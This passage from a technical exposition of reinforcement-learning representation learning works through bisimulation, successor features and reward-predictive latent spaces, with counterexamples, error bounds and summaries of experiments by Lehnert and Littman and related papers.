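A wave's eigenvalue is largest when cos(2πj/100) equals γ. Rewards in Ollivier's tasks may also depend on the action, which adds the same amount to every wave's eigenvalue and so doesn't change their order. For γ = 0.9, the best pair of features has j = 7, with an eigenvalue of 5.26, compared with 1.31 for j = 1. The best j is 2 for γ = 0.99 and 1 for γ = 0.999.

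By this criterion, the pair that can guide an agent to any goal on the cycle is a poor choice at γ = 0.9. Under a strong penalty, the agent moves almost at random and rarely gets far, so it mainly benefits from knowing which direction to favour when a goal is a few steps away. Without the penalty, an agent would do badly with the j = 7 pair, because the fitted reward for a single goal would have seven equal peaks about 14 states apart. The agent would walk to the nearest peak, which is the goal only if the agent starts within about seven steps of it. Ollivier does not say how large T must be in practice and leaves open how an agent could learn the optimal features from data.

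## When states with the same or similar latent vectors can share predictions

Training with a small latent dimension can give several states the same or nearly the same latent vector. The predictions the agent computes from that vector then apply to all of those states. Whether the predictions are right for each state depends on the kind of vector, whether transitions are random, and the policy the agent follows.

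### One-hot vectors and bisimilar states

To prove that two states are bisimilar, it is enough to find one division of all states into classes that puts the two together and meets two conditions. For every action, states in the same class must have equal expected rewards and equal probabilities of moving into each class. (Some older definitions compare whole distributions of rewards. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, note that equal expected rewards are enough to preserve optimal values.)

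Lehnert and Littman's first theorem is the result mentioned earlier, that states with the same one-hot vector are bisimilar if the linear action model makes no error. The proof is short. Let s and s̃ both have the vector e_i, which has its 1 in position i. The model predicts rewards and next vectors from e_i alone. Since its predictions are exact, both states have the same expected reward and the same expected next latent vector for every action. An expected one-hot vector is a list of probabilities:

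E[ φ(s′) | s, a ] = ( Pr(next class is 1), …, Pr(next class is n) )

Equal expected vectors therefore mean equal probabilities of moving into each class, which is the second condition.

The second theorem reaches the same conclusion from successor features. It assumes that the reward weights are exact and that, for one latent policy π, the matrices F_a satisfy the Bellman equation in every state:

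φ(s)ᵀ F_a = φ(s)ᵀ + γ E[ φ(s′)ᵀ | s, a ] F^π

Row i of F^π is the average of row i of the matrices F_a, weighted by the policy's action probabilities for class i. If s and s̃ share a vector, the left side of the equation is the same for both, so E[φ(s′)ᵀ]F^π is the same too. The expected next vectors are therefore equal if F^π is invertible. To show that it is, we average the equation over the states of each class and then over the policy's actions. This gives F^π = I + γM^πF^π, where M^π contains the average probabilities of moving between classes. Rearranging gives (I − γM^π)F^π = I, so F^π is invertible. The first theorem's argument then completes the proof.

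Lehnert and Littman add that if the condition holds for one latent policy, it holds for all. Each policy needs its own matrices F_a, but the grouping of states stays the same. An agent can therefore test a one-hot representation with any convenient latent policy, such as choosing actions at random.

States that share a vector in an exact one-hot model also have equal values under every latent policy. Such a policy has the same action probabilities for all states with the same vector, so the Bellman equation for the classes is

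v_i = Σ_a π(e_i, a) [ w_a(i) + γ Σ_j M_a(i, j) v_j ]

where w_a(i) is entry i of the reward weights. Giving every state the value of its class also solves the Bellman equation of the full task. That equation has only one solution, so these are the true values.

By the theorems, states with equal latent vectors are bisimilar, but bisimilar states may have different latent vectors. For an exact one-hot model and the random policy, however, equal successor features imply equal latent vectors, because F̄ is invertible and so has no two equal rows.

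### A merge that successor features expose

A representation can predict every immediate reward correctly and still merge states that it should keep separate. In the three-state chain, s1 and s2 both give a reward of 0, so merging them causes no error in predicting the next reward. But they are not bisimilar, because s2 leads to the rewarding state and s1 leads only to s2.

If every walk in the agent's data starts in s1, the agent visits s1 and s2 equally often. Its model then gives the merged class a probability of 0.5 of moving to s3 and predicts a second reward of 0.5. The true second reward is 0 from s1 and 1 from s2. If three quarters of the walks start in s2 instead, the estimated probability becomes 0.8. Lehnert and Littman point out that the model depends on how often the agent visits each state. This dependence disappears when the merged states are bisimilar, because they then have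 the same transition probabilities.

The two states have successor features (1.9, 8.1) and (1, 9), which are 1.27 apart. Because the states share a latent vector, any prediction made from it is wrong by at least 0.64 for at least one of them, and more data cannot remove this error.

### Equal values, different best actions

Predicting values can completely fail to reveal that two states shouldn't be merged, as Lehnert and Littman showed with an example of states A and B. In a version with the properties they describe, action a leads from A to D and from B to C, while action b leads from A to C and from B to D. These moves give no reward. The agent then stays in C or D forever. C gives a reward of 0.5 for either action, while D gives 1 for a and 0 for b.

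Under the random policy, C and D both give an average reward of 0.5 per step and have a value of 5, so each action in A and B has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A representation built to predict these action values can merge A and B without error. But an agent that repeats a in D gets a return of 10, while the return from C is never more than 5. The best action is therefore a in A and b in B, each with a value of 9.

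If an agent that has merged A and B always chooses a, it gets 9 from A and 4.5 from B. Changing the action probabilities raises the value of one state and lowers the value of the other by the same amount, so the average over the two states stays at 6.75.

If A and B share one one-hot vector, and C and D each have their own, the random policy's successor features after action a are (1, 0, 9) from A and (1, 9, 0) from B. The values of a in A and B are equal only because the average reward is the same in C and D.

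A merge based on optimal action values would have kept A and B apart, since action a is worth 9 in A and 4.5 in B. Ni and colleagues show how such values relate to reward prediction. Suppose a representation determines the optimal action values Q* and also the probabilities of each next latent vector. The expected reward is then

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′) ]

Both terms on the right depend only on the latent vector and the action, so the representation also predicts the reward. It therefore gives the same latent vector only to bisimilar states. The optimal values alone don't determine how much of an action's value comes from the next reward and how much from later ones.

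### Real-valued vectors can hide a random outcome

The first theorem relied on the fact that the average of one-hot vectors reveals how likely each of them is. Other vectors need not have this property. In Lehnert and Littman's five-state task, A leads to C, which pays 0.5 per step, and B leads with equal probability to D or E, which pay 1 and 0. If φ(C) lies halfway between φ(D) and φ(E), A and B have the same expected next vector, and a linear model can give them the same latent vector without making an error. (For γ = 0.9, Lehnert and Littman print 3.5 for some of the expected successor features of this task where the correct value is 4.5.)

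A and B are not bisimilar, but merging them does no harm in this task because both states have the same expected rewards (0, 0.5, 0.5 and so on) and the agent has no choice to make. Lehnert and Littman note that the representation cannot predict the probability of a particular reward sequence, such as 0, 1, 1 from B.

The merge does cause harm once the agent can react to where it ends up. The following extension is worked out here and does not come from Lehnert and Littman. Let there be two actions, x and y, which have the same effect in A and B but pay differently afterwards:

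| State | Reward for x | Reward for y | Latent vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, ½, ½) |
| D | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| E | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |

A three-dimensional linear action model is exact, with the errors ε_r, ε_p and ε_ψ all 0. Its weights are w_x = (0, 1, 0) and w_y = (0, 0, 1), and both actions have the matrix with rows (0, ½, ½), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every fixed sequence of actions has an expected reward of 0 for the first step and 0.5 for each later one, whether it starts from A or B. From B, whichever action comes next is right in only one of the two possible states.

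A latent policy can do better because D and E have different vectors. If it chooses x in D and y in E, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in either state, so both are worth 10 and B is worth 9. The reward in C is 0.5 per step whatever the agent does, so C is worth 5 and A is worth 4.5. B is therefore worth twice as much as A under this policy, although they have the same latent vector.

Lehnert and Littman's fourth theorem gives an error bound of 0 here for value estimates under every latent policy. But any estimate computed from the shared vector is off by at least 2.25 for at least one of A and B, so the theorem needs a further premise. The earlier counterexample, with three states that each lead only to themselves, showed that a weighted sum of the latent vector's entries may not fit a policy's values. In the two-action task, no function of the latent vector fits them.

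The gap can lead an agent to a bad decision. Suppose there is also a state S, where x leads to A with a reward of 0.5 and y leads to B with no reward. A fourth latent dimension for S keeps the model exact. An agent that gives A and B the same value chooses x for the extra 0.5, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.55. Choosing y would have given a total of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

### Means and distributions

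Ni and colleagues distinguish representations that determine the whole distribution of the next latent vector from those that determine only its mean. They prove that a representation determines the whole distribution and the expected reward exactly when it merges only bisimilar states. The result also covers agents that see only part of the state and have to summarise their history of observations. In that setting, a summary that determines both the distribution and the expected reward is called an information state.

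They class Lehnert and Littman's model as predicting only the mean, for both real-valued and one-hot vectors. This is right for real-valued vectors but too cautious for one-hot vectors, because their mean gives the whole distribution.

A squared-error loss does not notice the difference between A and B. Its expected value splits into two parts:

E‖ prediction − φ(s′) ‖² = ‖ prediction − E[φ(s′)] ‖² + E‖ φ(s′) − E[φ(s′)] ‖²

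The prediction (0, ½, ½) makes the first part 0 for both states. The second part is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, since D and E each lie at a squared distance of 0.5 from their midpoint. No prediction can reduce this second part, so training on the loss does not push the model to separate the two states.

*Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent loses nothing by planning with expected next features if its value function is a weighted sum of the features. With V(s′) = φ(s′) · v, the expected value of the next state is E[φ(s′)] · v, which depends only on the mean of the next features. The fourth theorem does not assume such a value function. In the two-action task, the values of D and E require v₂ = v₃ = 10. With these weights, C has a value of 10 instead of 5, so A and B both have a value of 9.

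Wan and colleagues also suggest adding features to fix this. Suppose an action switches on one of two features, each with probability 0.5 and never both. The mean of the two features doesn't show that they never occur together, but the mean of a third feature that is 1 only when both are on would. In the two-action task, a feature that is 1 only in C would have an expected next value of 1 from A and 0 from B, so an exact model would have to give A and B different vectors.

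Planning with action values causes a related problem. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) argues that when transitions are random, an agent with expected next features and linear value functions has to update state values instead of action values. In its experiment on a corridor with random moves, a planner with action values and an expectation model did not reach optimal behaviour, while one-step Q-learning matched a planner that had the true model. The two-action task shows how this can happen. Action x is worth 10 in D and 9 in E, while y is worth 9 in D and 10 in E. Each action averages 9.5 over the two states, so a planner that picks the best action at the mean vector expects 9.5, but an agent that sees which state it has reached gets 10. Switching to state values solves this for B but not for A, because the weights still overvalue C.

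Each of the following conditions guarantees that states with equal vectors have equal values, provided that the model is exact.

| Condition | Are the values also a weighted sum of φ(s)? |
|---|---|
| One-hot vectors, any latent policy | Yes |
| Deterministic transitions, any latent policy | Not always |
| Equal distributions of next latent vectors, any latent policy | Not always |
| Action probabilities that ignore the latent vector | Yes |

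With deterministic transitions, the mean is the next vector itself, so two states that share a vector also share the next one. A latent policy then produces the same actions and rewards from both. The second column is not "yes" in that row because the earlier three-state counterexample was deterministic. A policy that ignores the latent vector cannot use the difference between D and E. Its values are φ(s) · (I − γM̄)⁻¹w̄, where M̄ and w̄ are averages over its action probabilities.

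A mean determines the probabilities whenever no two different mixtures of the latent vectors have the same mean, as with one-hot vectors. At most n + 1 vectors can satisfy this condition in n dimensions. The cycle of 100 states has 100 vectors in two dimensions, so it violates the condition. For example, an action that jumps to state 0 or 50 with equal probability has the mean (0, 0), and so does one that jumps to 25 or 75 with equal probability.

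The distinction made little difference when Ni and colleagues trained agents on standard simulated-robot tasks, which are nearly deterministic. Squared-error losses and losses that compare distributions gave similar results. When the researchers added 16 to 256 inputs of pure noise, the squared error and one of the distribution losses did better than the other distribution loss. This suggests that random inputs alone do not make mean predictions fail. However, the noise was irrelevant to the reward, so the experiment did not test cases like B, where the best action depends on a random outcome.

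### Nearly equal vectors

Trained vectors are rarely identical, so suppose that φ(s) and φ(s̃) are at most δ apart. To predict the reward after a fixed sequence of T actions, the model multiplies both vectors by the same matrices and then by the same reward weights. Each matrix lengthens a difference by at most a factor of M, and the reward weight vector has norm at most W, so the two predictions differ by at most δWM^{T−1}.

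The true expected reward from each state can also differ from its prediction, by at most the T-step error from the linear model section. That error counts twice, once for each state:

| E[r_T | s, a₁, …, a_T] − E[r_T | s̃, a₁, …, a_T] | ≤ δ W M^{T−1} + 2 [ ε_r + ε_p W (1 + M + … + M^{T−2}) ]

With δ = 0.05, W = M = 1, both errors equal to 0.01 and T = 10, the bound is 0.05 + 2 × (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.25. The distance between the vectors contributes only 0.05, so the bound would still be 0.20 if the vectors were identical. The table shows how the bound changes with the horizon and with M.

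| Step T | M = 0.9 | M = 1 | M = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.35 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the last entry guarantees nothing. For M = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of the bounds over all steps is 2.5, of which δ contributes 0.5. The difference in value is therefore at most 2.5 under any policy that ignores the latent vector, but that is a quarter of the largest possible value.

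The same reasoning applies to successor features. The predictions φ(s)ᵀF_a and φ(s̃)ᵀF_a are at most ‖F_a‖δ apart, and each lies within ε_ψ/(1 − γ) of the true successor features. Hence

‖ ψ(s, a) − ψ(s̃, a) ‖ ≤ ‖F_a‖ δ + 2ε_ψ/(1 − γ)

If ‖F_a‖ is 10, which is about right for column world, then δ = 0.05 and ε_ψ = 0.01 give a bound of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Most of the bound now comes from the distance between the vectors, because F_a adds up the effect of that distance over all later steps.

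Neither bound covers policies that react to small differences between vectors. A latent policy must treat states with equal vectors alike, but it can act differently in states whose vectors are only nearly equal. On the cycle, suppose the reward in state s is cos(2πs/100). The vectors of states 25 and 26 are 0.063 apart. Suppose a latent policy walks left from state 25 towards state 0, where the reward is 1, and right from state 26 towards state 50, where it is −1, then steps back and forth at its destination. With γ = 0.9, state 25 has a value of 4.3 and state 26 has a value of −4.8, although the model is exact and transitions are deterministic.

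Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, therefore limit their guarantee to policies whose values change gradually with the latent vector. They require that the values of two latent vectors differ by at most K times the distance between them. For such a policy, and for each action, they prove

| Q(s, a) − Q(s̃, a) | ≤ K ‖φ(s) − φ(s̃)‖ + 2 ( L_r + γ K L_p ) / (1 − γ)

Here L_r is the largest reward error, and L_p is the largest error in the predicted distribution of the next latent vector. The Wasserstein distance measures this second error as the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the latent model's transitions do not move nearby vectors apart too quickly, such a K exists for the model's optimal policy and for policies with the same action probabilities in every state.

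For A and B in the two-action task, this error is greater than 0. After A, all the probability is at φ(C). After B, it is split between φ(D) and φ(E), which are each 0.71 from φ(C). A model has to predict one distribution for both A and B, so its prediction is at least 0.35 away from one of the true distributions. With the best prediction, K is about 7.1 and the bound is 45. This is ten times the actual gap of 4.5, but a bound based on the means would have been 0.

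### Bisimulation metrics

Bisimulation metrics approach near equality from the other side, by measuring how different two states are before anyone chooses a representation. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, introduced them as a quantitative version of bisimilarity. In the form that *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adopts, the distance satisfies

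d(s, s̃) = max_a [ | r(s, a) − r(s̃, a) | + γ W_d( p(· | s, a), p(· | s̃, a) ) ]

W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states, using d itself as the distance between individual states. The definition is recursive, like the Bellman equation, and one can solve it by starting from d = 0 and repeatedly applying the right side.

The bisimulation distance d(s, s̃) between two states is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar, as *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) shows for continuous tasks. The distance is also an upper bound on the difference between their optimal values, a result that *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives as |V*(s) − V*(s̃)| ≤ d(s, s̃).

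In the two-action task, C differs from D by 0.5 at every step, which adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The same holds for C and E. The distance between A and B is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which equals the gap between their optimal values. The table compares this with other examples and includes the distance under the random policy. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) defines this distance for any policy by replacing the maximum over actions with the policy's average rewards and transitions.

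| States | Distance, all actions | Distance, random policy | Gap in optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, two-action task | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| A and B, original five-state task | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| A and B with different best actions | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre and right, column world | 10 | 1.3 | 0 |

In these examples, the distance over all actions rules out every harmful merge, but also some harmless ones. The distance between A and B is the same in the original five-state task, where merging them is harmless, as in the two-action version. In column world, any two different columns are 10 apart, the maximum. For example, an agent that always moves up collects 1 per step in the right column and nothing in the centre.

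The random-policy distance has the opposite weakness. It is 0 for the two states with different best actions, so an agent that relied on it would make the same mistake as one that compared values. The third row also shows that merging states with equal optimal values can be unsafe. A and B both have an optimal value of 9, but an agent can only achieve it in both states by choosing a different action in each.

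For exact linear models with deterministic transitions, the distance δ between two states' latent vectors limits their bisimulation distance d(s, s̃), which is the largest discounted sum of reward differences that any action sequence can produce. The rewards at step T differ by at most δWM^{T−1}, so d(s, s̃) ≤ δW/(1 − γM) if γM < 1. On the cycle with the cosine reward, neighbouring states have δ = 0.063 and W = M = 1, so their optimal values differ by at most 0.63. States with nearby vectors can therefore share estimates of the optimal value, even though the values of the erratic policy above differed by 9.

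Approximate state abstraction uses these distances to build a smaller task by merging states that lie within some ε of each other. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) summarises the guarantee that, if the metric weights the future at least as heavily as the value function does, the optimal values of the smaller task are close to the original ones, with a worst-case error that grows linearly with ε. A designer can therefore bound the accuracy lost by a coarser grouping, whereas choosing a latent dimension n gives no such bound in advance.

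The drawback is the computation the distances require. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* calls its own computation methods unsatisfactory. Lehnert and Littman present avoiding the Wasserstein distance as an advantage of their loss. Comparing only means loses no accuracy with one-hot vectors, because the mean gives the full distribution, but with real-valued vectors it is the reason A and B can merge.

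### States that the data missed

All of these bounds use the largest error over every state and action, which training does not measure because a learner sees only a finite set of transitions. Lehnert and Littman say that estimating ε_r and ε_ψ from such data requires further assumptions, such as a finite number of states. In their experiments, they collect enough random moves to cover every state and action. Without that coverage, they expect the representation to predict only some reward sequences accurately.

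Their φ is a table with one row per state. A state missing from the data would keep its random initial vector, so any closeness to another state's vector would be accidental. A neural network can compute a meaningful vector for an unseen state, but it has to place that state correctly in the latent space. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* gives an example with two points, p and q, in a square region where all states should share one latent vector. The data contain action a only at p and action b only at q. To learn that p and q should share a vector, the agent has to predict what b would do at p and what a would do at q. This works only if the network makes the same prediction for each action across the whole square.

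A small average error is not enough either. Suppose 99 of 100 states have no reward error and the other has an error of 1. The average is 0.01, the figure used above for T = 10, but ε_r is 1 and the bound rises from 0.25 to 2.23. A squared-error loss would reveal the problem, since its average is 100 times higher than if every state had an error of 0.01. But if the agent rarely visits the bad state, that state contributes little to the loss.

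Gelada and colleagues note that data from many regions are often unavailable in large tasks, so the worst-case error cannot be measured or minimised. They prove a second set of bounds that use average errors over the states and actions a policy visits in the long run. These bounds suit neural network training, but they limit only the average error in value along the policy's own path. They give no guarantee for a particular pair of states, and a different policy may mostly visit states where the model is poor.

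## Learning a compressed latent space from data

The bounds in the last section apply to any latent space, however the agent came by it. To find one with small errors, Lehnert and Littman use gradient descent, which changes all the numbers in a model step by step in the direction that lowers a loss. The data are transitions (s, a, r, s′) from an agent that acts at random, and the loss adds up three terms over all transitions:

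L = Σᵢ ( φ(sᵢ)ᵀ w_{aᵢ} − rᵢ )² + α_ψ Σᵢ ‖ φ(sᵢ)ᵀ F_{aᵢ} − yᵢ ‖² + α_N Σᵢ ( ‖φ(sᵢ)‖² − 1 )²

with the target yᵢ = φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + γ φ(s′ᵢ)ᵀ F̄

The first term is the error in the predicted reward, the second is the successor-feature error, and the third penalises latent vectors whose length is not 1. The designer sets the weights α_ψ and α_N. Gradient descent adjusts the reward weights w_a, the matrices F_a and the latent vectors, which Lehnert and Littman store in a table with one row of n numbers per state.

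### What each term prevents

The successor-feature term separates states that give the same immediate reward but lead to different states, such as s1 and s2 in the three-state chain. Lehnert and Littman warn that if the term's weight, α_ψ, is too small, the model may predict only the next reward correctly, not later ones.

However, this term alone does not require the latent vectors to contain any information about the task. If φ(s) is the zero vector in every state, the prediction and the target are both 0, so the term is 0 whatever the matrices are. With γ = 0.9, the term is also 0 if every state has the same vector c and every F_a is 10 times the identity matrix, because the prediction is 10c and the target is c + 0.9 × 10c = 10c. Training has collapsed if all states end up with the same or nearly the same latent vector.

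The reward term discourages the model from giving every state the same vector. If all cells of column world share a vector, the model has to predict the same reward for moving right from every column. The best single prediction is 2/3, which is wrong for every column. This effect is weak when rewards are rare. If one transition in 100 has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, a model that maps every state to the zero vector has an average reward loss of only 0.01. Early in training, a model with a much larger successor-feature error can lower its total loss by shrinking all its vectors.

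The length penalty rules out the zero vector. It also fixes the scale of the latent vectors, so the optimiser cannot lower the loss just by shrinking them. Dividing all latent vectors by 10 and multiplying all reward weights by 10 leaves every reward prediction unchanged but divides the successor-feature term by 100. This does not improve the model, because the bound on later rewards depends on the product ε_p W, which stays the same.

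The penalty does not prevent all states from collapsing to the same vector of length 1, because that vector satisfies both the second and the third term. Only the reward term rules this out, and only if the data contain rewards that differ between states. If every reward is 0, all states are bisimilar, so mapping them to the same vector is correct.

Lehnert and Littman treat the target yᵢ as a constant in each gradient step, although it contains latent vectors and matrices that are still changing. Otherwise, gradient descent could reduce the error by shrinking the latent vectors towards 0. For example, take one state that leads to itself and a latent vector with a single entry, with φ = 1, F = 5 and γ = 0.9. The prediction is 5 and the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If gradient descent could also change the target, the error would be −0.5φ, and the updates to φ would shrink it towards 0. With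 the target fixed at 5.5, gradient descent increases φ to raise the prediction. F grows as well, and the error vanishes once F reaches 10. A constant target removes the direct push towards 0, but zero remains a solution, and vectors can still shrink if F starts out too large.

### Column world and puddle world

For column world, Lehnert and Littman set n = 3 and α_ψ = 1 and used no length penalty. They gave the optimiser the full transition and reward tables instead of sampled transitions. The latent vectors started with random entries between 0 and 1, so the nine cells were scattered through the space. After training, the cells formed three groups, one per column. A linear action model trained on one-step predictions grouped the cells the same way.

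Because the reward predictions have rank 3, any exact three-dimensional model must group the cells this way. The run shows that gradient descent can find such a model from a random start, at least on a task with nine states and no sampling noise.

The second experiment used puddle world, a 10×10 grid in which the agent receives 1 for reaching a goal and −1 whenever it enters a puddle. Moves fail 5% of the time. Lehnert and Littman collected 10,000 random transitions, an average of 25 for each pair of cell and action. They set n = 80 and took 50,000 gradient steps with 50 transitions each. Of the settings they tried, a weight α_ψ of 0.01 worked best. The successor feature model did best with no length penalty, and the linear action model did best with a penalty weight of 0.1.

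They then grouped the 100 learned vectors by repeatedly merging the closest ones. The groups consisted of neighbouring cells, although nothing in the training data described the layout of the grid. This makes sense because the agent has to know roughly where it is to predict when it will reach the puddle or the goal. But this kind of clustering produces groups even if no two vectors are equal. The maps show which cells have the most similar vectors, not that the model has merged those cells.

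Lehnert and Littman compared predicted with true expected rewards on 100 random sequences of 200 actions. They also computed the true values of several policies, from nearly greedy to mostly random, and fitted each set of values with a weighted sum of the latent vector's entries. Both learned models predicted rewards far better than random latent vectors did. The linear successor feature model gave better reward predictions than the linear action model, but worse value estimates. Lehnert and Littman consider these differences insignificant and attribute them to the two losses leading the optimiser to different local optima.

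Going from 100 cells to 80 dimensions is mild compression. With n = 80, the model learns about 34,000 numbers: 8,000 in the table of latent vectors and 25,920 in the four matrices and reward weights. That is only 16% fewer than the 40,400 needed by a model with a one-hot vector for every cell. Real-valued vectors with 80 entries can also easily keep 100 cells distinct. The experiment supports the claim that the loss leads to useful predictions, but it provides little evidence about how well the method would find a small latent space in a large task.

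### Finding the number of classes

Lehnert and Littman's loss requires the designer to choose n and a neural network to predict long vectors of real numbers very accurately. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* avoids both requirements by replacing the loss with an algorithm that sorts states into classes and determines the number of classes. Its networks only have to classify, which neural networks often do better than predicting exact numbers.

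The algorithm starts with all states in one class. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the reward for each state and action, and put states into different classes if their predicted rewards differ by more than a threshold ε_r, summed over the actions.
2. Represent each state by the one-hot vector of its class. Count the transitions between classes in the data to estimate M̄, and compute F̄ = (I − γM̄)⁻¹.
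3. Train a network to predict the probabilities p(s, a) of the next class. The estimated successor features are φ(s)ᵀ + γ p(s, a)ᵀ F̄.
4. Split the classes wherever the estimates differ by more than a threshold ε_ψ, again summed over the actions. Return to step 2 until the classes stop changing.

At the end, another network learns to assign new observations to the classes.

In the three-state chain, step 1 puts s1 and s2 in one class because both give zero reward, and s3 in another. If s1 and s2 are equally common in the data, half of the observed transitions from the merged class stay in it. With γ = 0.9, the row of F̄ for this class is (1.82, 8.18). The estimated successor features are then (2.64, 7.36) for s1, which leads back to the merged class, and (1, 9) for s2, which leads to s3. These two vectors are 2.31 apart, so the algorithm splits the class. The next round changes nothing, and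 the algorithm stops with three classes.

The true successor features of s1 are (1.9, 8.1), so its estimate is wrong. The error arises because F̄ averages over two unlike states. It doesn't matter here because the algorithm uses only the difference between the estimates. For two states in the same class, this difference is γ times the difference in their next-class probabilities, multiplied by F̄. Because F̄ is invertible, the estimates are equal only if the probabilities are equal, which is the second condition for bisimilarity.

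### When the algorithm provably works

The convergence theorem guarantees that the algorithm finds a reward-predictive representation with as few classes as possible. It requires that

γ < 1/2 and 0 < ε_ψ < (2/3) × (1 − γ/(1 − γ))

The networks' reward predictions must also be within ε_r/2 of the true values, and their successor features within ε_ψ/2. For γ = 0.4, the condition limits ε_ψ to 0.22.

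The condition on γ keeps a later round from merging states that an earlier round separated. States in different classes start with different one-hot vectors, but their later visits could cancel this difference unless γ is below 1/2, which gives those visits too little weight. An implementation that compares only states within the same class cannot undo a split, so it does not need the condition for this purpose.

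Two steps in the proof need repair. The proof takes the distance between two one-hot vectors to be 2, which is the sum of their absolute differences. The paper uses Euclidean distance, which gives √2, so the factor 2/3 becomes √2/3, or about 0.47. The proof also compares successor features one action at a time, whereas the algorithm sums the differences over all actions. With four actions, prediction errors that the theorem allows could sum to four times the threshold and split a class that should stay together. To prevent this, the allowed error would have to be divided by the number of actions.

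The theorem does not cover the experiments, because the researchers set ε_ψ to 1.0 and 0.8, while the theorem's condition allows at most 0.67, even at γ = 0. They also report that discount factors much higher than 1/2 worked in their simulations.

### Clustering points and images

In the first experiment, the agent moved through a 4×4 column world but saw only a random point within its current cell, so it almost never saw the same observation twice. The algorithm recovered the columns from 1,000 training trajectories. After the second refinement, it predicted the reward sequences of 100 new trajectories with zero error.

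The harder experiment was a combination lock with three dials. Each observation is three handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The right dial is broken and spins at random, and the agent receives a reward when the left and centre dials both show 9. The lock has 1,000 combinations, but only the 100 settings of the left and centre dials matter. The researchers trained ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, from random weights on 10,000 trajectories.

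The algorithm found exactly 100 classes and ignored the right dial, which cut the number of combinations tenfold. It set some images aside and assigned all the others to the correct class. On 1,000 trajectories with new digit images, nearly all reward sequences were correct. The remaining errors occurred when the network misclassified an image.

The count of 100 classes also depended on a filter. Small prediction errors had produced some spurious classes with very few images, so the researchers removed any class with less than 0.25% of the data, discarding less than 0.5% of the data in total. Such a filter could also remove a real class that the agent rarely visits, so the designer still has to judge how rare a genuine situation may be. The algorithm also needs all the data at once, and the researchers leave open how an agent could run it while still exploring. Because every combination gets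 its own class, each relevant dial multiplies the number of classes. If the third dial worked, the lock would need 1,000 classes, although three separate groups of ten features would describe it.

### Reusing the learned network

The researchers then froze the trained network and reused it on three changed locks. In the first, an action swaps the first two digits, and in the second, the centre dial turns the other way. Both also have a new winning combination. In the third, the left dial is broken instead of the right one. The agent with the frozen network learned only one final layer, which turns the class into action values. The researchers compared this agent with two DQN agents, one starting from random weights and the other from the weights it had learned on the original lock. Each agent had 100 episodes per task, and the researchers repeated every run 20 times.

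The agent with the frozen network collected the most reward on all three locks. The pre-trained DQN agent did worse than the agent with random weights because it began by repeating behaviour that no longer worked.

The result for the third lock is surprising because the frozen network merges states that differ only in the right dial, which now matters. The researchers explain that the agent could still tell when the centre dial showed 9, and could then keep turning the right dial until the reward came. The agent's advantage therefore doesn't show that the latent space suited this lock. The agent could not have predicted rewards from that space, but it could follow a simple routine that happened to work.

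### Collapse in deep networks

The clustering algorithm avoids collapse because it never reduces a loss by moving latent vectors together. The standard way to learn successor features with a deep network can collapse, because it trains the encoder, the network that produces φ, by gradient descent on the successor-feature loss. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) points out that constant features minimise this loss. The loss is zero when φ is a constant c₁ and ψ is a constant c₂ with c₁ = (1 − γ)c₂, as in the example with the shared vector above.

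In an experiment with the usual training in a two-room grid world with image inputs, the average cosine similarity between the successor features of different states approached 1, meaning that the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The features formed no distinct clusters, and the agent performed poorly.

Earlier methods added something to the loss. Some made the network reconstruct its input, others pushed the features to be orthogonal or trained them before the task began. Chua and colleagues argue that these additions cost computation or interfere with learning the task. They instead drop the vector-valued successor-feature loss and use two scalar ones:

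L_w = ½ ( r − φ(s′) · w )²

L_ψ = ½ ( r + γ max_{a′} ψ(s′, a′, w) · w − ψ(s, a, w) · w )²

The features φ are the encoder's output, scaled to length 1, and the network computes ψ from that output and w. The first loss trains only w. A stop-gradient makes training treat φ as a constant, so this loss doesn't change the encoder. The second loss trains everything else. It is the ordinary Q-learning loss with the action value written as ψ · w, and its target comes from an older copy of the network.

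Constant features no longer minimise the loss, because a constant ψ · w cannot match values that differ between states. Like the reward term in Lehnert and Littman's loss, this protection depends on rewards. Until the agent finds a reward, all its targets can be 0, and the loss does not stop different states from having the same features.

Chua and colleagues also claim that minimising the two losses minimises the original successor-feature loss. This does not follow for a single w, because the two losses constrain only the product ψ · w. If w = (1, 0), the second entry of ψ can take any value without affecting either loss, although a wrong value would increase the original loss. One of their experiments supports the claim better. They trained a separate network to recover the true successor representation from the learned ψ, and its error was consistently low in a grid world with a central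 wall. The learned ψ therefore contained the information, though a linear map might not be able to recover it.

The experiments used images from 10×10 grid worlds, a three-dimensional maze with four rooms, and simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the grids and the maze, agents alternated between two tasks, encountering each twice, and lost their stored experience at every switch. With five runs per setting, the new method learned as well as or better than a Double DQN agent and successor-feature agents with reconstruction, orthogonality or fixed random features. In a version of the maze where some rooms were slippery, so that a random action replaced the chosen one at least 30% of the time, the other successor-feature methods failed to learn the second task. Removing the stop-gradient worsened learning in the four-room maze.

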